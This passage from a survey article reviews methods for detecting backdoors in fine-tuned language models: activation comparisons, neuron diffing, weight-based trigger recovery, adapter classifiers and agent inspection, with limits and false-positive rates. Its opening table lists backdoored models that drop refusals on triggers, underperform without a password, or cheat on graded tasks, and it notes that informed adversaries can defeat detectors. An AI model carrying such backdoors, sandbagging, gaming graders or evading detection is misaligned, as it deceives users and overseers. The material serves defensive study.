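| BEEAR-5 | Drops refusals after lines from Shakespeare | 205 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Drops refusals after a secret suffix | 65 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Drops refusals after a secret suffix | 95 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Underperforms unless given a password | 26 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo | Cheats on automatically graded tasks | 22 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
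| Qwen 2.5, as released | Possible political censorship | 5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, as released | Possible political censorship | 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The third column gives the average score of prompts that set off the behavior, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. It is very large for some models, but a provider could calculate it only if it already had the trigger. The ranking score is closer to what a provider would see. For each of the eight backdoored models, at least one related group ranked in the top ten. A random order would do this about 4% to 21% of the time, depending on how many related groups the model had.

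The Harry Potter backdoor shows how this could help someone who doesn't know the trigger. None of the 518 groups matched the trigger exactly, but the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above average, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.74. By chance, one or two of the 518 groups would score above 2.74, but a score above 6 would be very rare. An auditor reading the top of the list would therefore have a good clue that the trigger involves Harry Potter, but not that it involves obsession.

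The researchers acknowledge that the method should not be expected to find a secret password from ordinary text, because nearby prompts reveal little about an arbitrary string. For the two SPY Lab models, the highest groups mostly concerned harmful requests. The reference model came from the same family but was not the model they had been trained from, so some of the difference may reflect ordinary variation in how the models handle refusals. A fine-tuning provider would not usually have this problem, because it has the exact base model.

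The test prompts also favored the method somewhat. The researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such groups. The perfect score for OLMo depends on a single relevant group, and OLMo's training consisted almost entirely of similar tasks.

For a release check, the main thing missing is a false positive rate on clean fine-tunes. Even a harmless model's ranking has a top item, so a provider would still need a rule for deciding when that item is suspicious. Legitimate specialization might also look suspicious. If a customer trained a model on Kashmiri text and the ordinary prompts contained almost none, the reference would not learn Kashmiri, and Kashmiri test prompts could produce a large gap for the same reason that a trigger does.

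The check also requires training a separate reference model for each suspect model. The signal typically leveled off after a few thousand prompts, but OpenAI recommends that customers start with 50 examples, so checking a small job could take much more computing than the job itself. That computing would be easier to justify for a model with many users.

Providers run the training, so they can check the group's score while it is under way. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the score became unusual within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still often fired on the wrong prompts. The researchers also found that an adversary who knew about the method could lower the score only by weakening the backdoor, but they tested this on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

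### Comparing individual neurons

The gap between two sets of activations shows which prompts are unusual, but not what the model has learned. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly it responds to the input. An auditor can therefore look at which passages activate a changed neuron and which words it makes more likely.

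They applied this to models with known backdoors and to models that misbehave more generally after fine-tuning. They found neurons responsible for the trained behavior and built auditing methods that detect the behavior from the weights. The comparison helps an auditor form a hypothesis, which is a different task from automatically deciding whether to release a model.

Another way to compare two models is to train a third network, called a crosscoder, to describe both sets of activations with one list of features. Features that belong mainly to the fine-tuned model may reveal what it learned. Khilar notes that this requires running about 100 million tokens of text through both models and takes tens of hours on a graphics processor, which would be expensive to repeat for every customer's fine-tuning job.

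### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, published in November 2026, reads the suspect's weights without running the suspect at all. It starts from the idea that a model trained to respond to the word "ledger" must have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. Both must come from the same base model.
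2. Run the base model to find how it represents each token in the vocabulary, then calculate how strongly the weight difference acts on that representation.
3. Repeat the calculation for pairs of clean fine-tunes to find the normal range for each token.
4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect falls outside the normal range, discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the highest.

Write ΔW for the difference in one of the model's weight matrices and x(k) for the base model's representation of token k. The raw score σ(k) is the length of ΔW · x(k), averaged over several matrices. The final score is

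z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of the token's raw score across the pairs of clean models. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 12 in the suspect model, while the clean pairs average 11.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its final score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, while the clean pairs average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its final score is 10, so it ranks above "the" despite its much smaller raw score.

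The method needs this adjustment because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. When Khilar ranked all the tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. On three triggers tested with both scores, the adjusted score found all three and the raw score found none. Five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference are enough for the calculation, and the clean models don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model.

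Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on newly trained backdoors. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 models. Eight were based on SmolLM2, which has 360 million weights, and six on GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. The training data also contained harmless phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so the method could not succeed just by detecting that the model had learned some introductory phrase.

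This is a remarkable result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but it covers a narrow range of cases. The 14 models use six triggers between them, all short fixed phrases, and share one task, answering questions about capital cities. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The method also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of a third model, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights, but Khilar leaves these out of the total because that model learned the underlying task poorly. Khilar did not test any larger models or compare the method with Microsoft's scanner on the same models. The experiments also showed that an adversary who knows how the method works can defeat it.

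The same scores can also provide a simpler check for whether a backdoor exists. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score from clean models held out of the calculation, and this flagged every backdoor in the study. In one experiment it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Adjusting for the overall size of each model's changes removed both false alarms and still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment. With only six clean models, the false positive rate after this adjustment could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The false alarms matter because the learning rate is an ordinary training setting that customers of some services can choose.

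A suspicious token doesn't show where the backdoor works inside the model. When Khilar reset all the weights the method reads to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working but the method still returned its trigger. As with the probe direction, the scores are evidence of what training did, but changing the weights they point to would not reliably repair the model.

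### Weight checks on larger models

*Watch the Weights* (2025) also compares a fine-tuned model with its base and doesn't need the fine-tuning data. It uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weight difference has the strongest effect, then monitors the model's activations along those directions for signs of behavior introduced by fine-tuning.

According to Khilar, the method flags 56% to 100% of prompts that contain a trigger and at most 1% of those that don't. This false positive rate is per prompt, so it can't be compared with a rate for whole models. A product that handles 100,000 ordinary prompts a day could produce up to 1,000 false alarms. The method also detects only behaviors that appear in the data used to calibrate it. Like a probe, it is more useful for monitoring prompts than for approving a model whose trigger has not yet appeared in a prompt.

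Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognize poisoned adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model fixed, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning. It also keeps the effects of fine-tuning separate from what the base model learned earlier. The classifiers use general properties of the extra weights, such as their size and direction, to predict whether an adapter is poisoned, but they don't identify a trigger.

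Khilar's review of this work reports AUROCs of 1.00, but in one study it covers, the AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. At 0.65, a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one only about two times in three. The thresholds also didn't carry over between models, so a provider could not calibrate the check on a small model and use it on a large one.

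These classifiers also need both benign and poisoned adapters to train on. One study used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A provider would have to train a similar collection and hope that its own backdoors resembled those an attacker would use. Khilar's method needs only clean fine-tunes, which are much easier to make, but it has not been tested at the sizes where the adapter classifiers failed.

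TrojAI, a US government research program on detecting backdoored AI, reached a similar conclusion about size. As Khilar quotes it, weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and becomes significantly less effective on large, complex ones. This may be because larger models have more spare capacity, so a backdoor can leave a less distinct mark on their weights. Microsoft achieved its 88% detection rate by running models of up to 14 billion weights, so the poor results for weight analysis do not imply that every method fails at that size.

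### AI agents that inspect weight edits

In Microsoft's November 2026 demonstration of "sleeper agents", advanced AI agents could spot the edited neurons. A provider could also have such an agent examine a model's weights for changes that seem out of place.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the unmodified originals. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. It also says no scan can prove a model safe beyond any doubt. Neither account gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so the result shows that agents can find such edits, but how often they would is unknown.

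The comparison works because legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights, while these edits make large changes to a few. That helps someone who downloads a model and wants to check it for tampering. It probably helps less against a customer who uploads poisoned examples, because the provider's ordinary training process then makes the changes, which may be spread across as many weights as in legitimate fine-tuning.

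Interpreting such broad changes is harder than spotting a few large ones. Khilar cites a study in which an advanced language model could not work out from a fine-tune's weights what the fine-tune had been trained to do. An AI agent may well be useful for inspection when it has the base model and specialized tools, as the auditing agents in earlier experiments did, but the public evidence doesn't yet support letting an agent that reads only the weights decide whether to release a model.

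### Whether defenses work outside their own tests

Researchers usually develop a defense against a particular kind of attack, so its results may not apply to other kinds. In May, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested methods under the same conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They grouped attacks and defenses by whether they occur before, during or after fine-tuning. For example, an attack before fine-tuning might tamper with the base model's weights, while one during fine-tuning might poison the data.

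They found that a defense from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. How well a defense worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already received safety training, so a provider cannot assume that a method tested on one model will protect its other models. The defenses included ways to prevent or remove harmful behavior as well as detect it, so this finding does not directly imply a lower detection rate for any method described above.

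The attacks didn't work reliably across models either. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open-weight ones. Earlier research had found that some backdoors transfer almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but these backdoors failed completely on the models tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. A provider that builds backdoored models to measure its detector must therefore check that each backdoor works, or it may count a harmless model as one the detector missed.

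Li and colleagues also found that completely benign training examples can weaken a model's safety training. So an honest customer's model may differ from its base model in ways that matter for safety without containing a backdoor. A provider who checks activations or weights could correctly detect the difference and still be wrong about its cause.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* separates flagging a poisoned model from revealing its backdoor, two tasks that other studies often combine. It tests detection methods on a range of attacks, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. A flag may be enough reason for a provider to delay a release and ask the customer questions, but it would be a weak basis for accusing anyone.

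### How the comparison with chips holds up

The base model plays a role similar to a golden chip, and clean fine-tunes show how much genuine models normally vary. In Khilar's calculation, a small change to a token's score stands out if that score hardly varies among clean fine-tunes. The same is true of the power measurements that Agrawal and colleagues combined to fingerprint chips. But experiments on chips cannot show how well a check will work on models.

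The provider's job is easier than a chip tester's in some respects. Reading weights involves no measurement noise, so the provider doesn't need to average repeated readings. The provider can also make additional clean fine-tunes whenever it can pay for the training, whereas a chip tester has to take some chips apart to confirm that they are golden.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as normal, because fine-tuned models are supposed to differ from one another, whereas chips from one production line differ only through accidents of manufacturing. A set of clean fine-tunes represents normal variation only for the kinds of customers and training settings it includes. A legitimate fine-tuning job can easily fall outside that range, as the false alarms caused by a different learning rate show.

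The same problem arises with models that people share online. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests. That change alters the weights, so a downloader who finds that a model differs from its base cannot tell from the difference alone whether someone also added a backdoor.

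Like a comparison with golden chips, subtraction cannot reveal anything the reference already contains. If a customer starts from a third party's open-weight model that already has a backdoor, subtracting that model removes the evidence. The comparison detects only what changed during fine-tuning, which is enough for a provider's own models but not for someone else's.

A tester can get evidence of a hardware trojan or a model backdoor without finding the exact trigger, provided that the test inputs come close enough. Inputs that switch some of a trojan's circuitry can make it easier to detect by its power use, even if they don't set off the payload. Similarly, with activation-matched fine-tuning, prompts near the Harry Potter trigger produced unusual activations without producing the Voldemort quote.

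A model has no equivalent of the chip designer's layout, though. An examiner with a microscope knows which cell belongs at each position, so a single wrong cell is suspicious, but nobody can say what an individual weight in a fine-tuned model ought to be. A hardware trojan's gates must also take up space and draw some current, whereas the theorems described earlier show that someone who sets a model's weights directly can, in some networks, leave no trace that any practical test could find. Those theorems do not cover a customer who only supplies data, but they show that weights are not fully equivalent to a chip's physical structure.

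### Running time and power use

The closest equivalent to a chip's side-channel test would measure how long a language model takes to answer, or how much power the computer uses while running it. None of the studies of language models discussed here does this, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a method that detects their backdoors this way.

Measuring power and timing will probably reveal less about a backdoor in a language model than about a hardware trojan in a chip. A hardware trojan adds gates, but ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of weights without adding any, so a standard language model performs almost the same number of calculations for each token whether or not it has a backdoor. An adapter can add some work, but an honest customer's adapter of the same size adds just as much. A payload that makes an answer longer will take the model more time to write, but by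 then the trigger has already appeared and the provider can read the answer. Chip testers measure power and timing because they cannot easily see what is happening inside a finished chip, whereas a provider can record a model's activations and weights directly.
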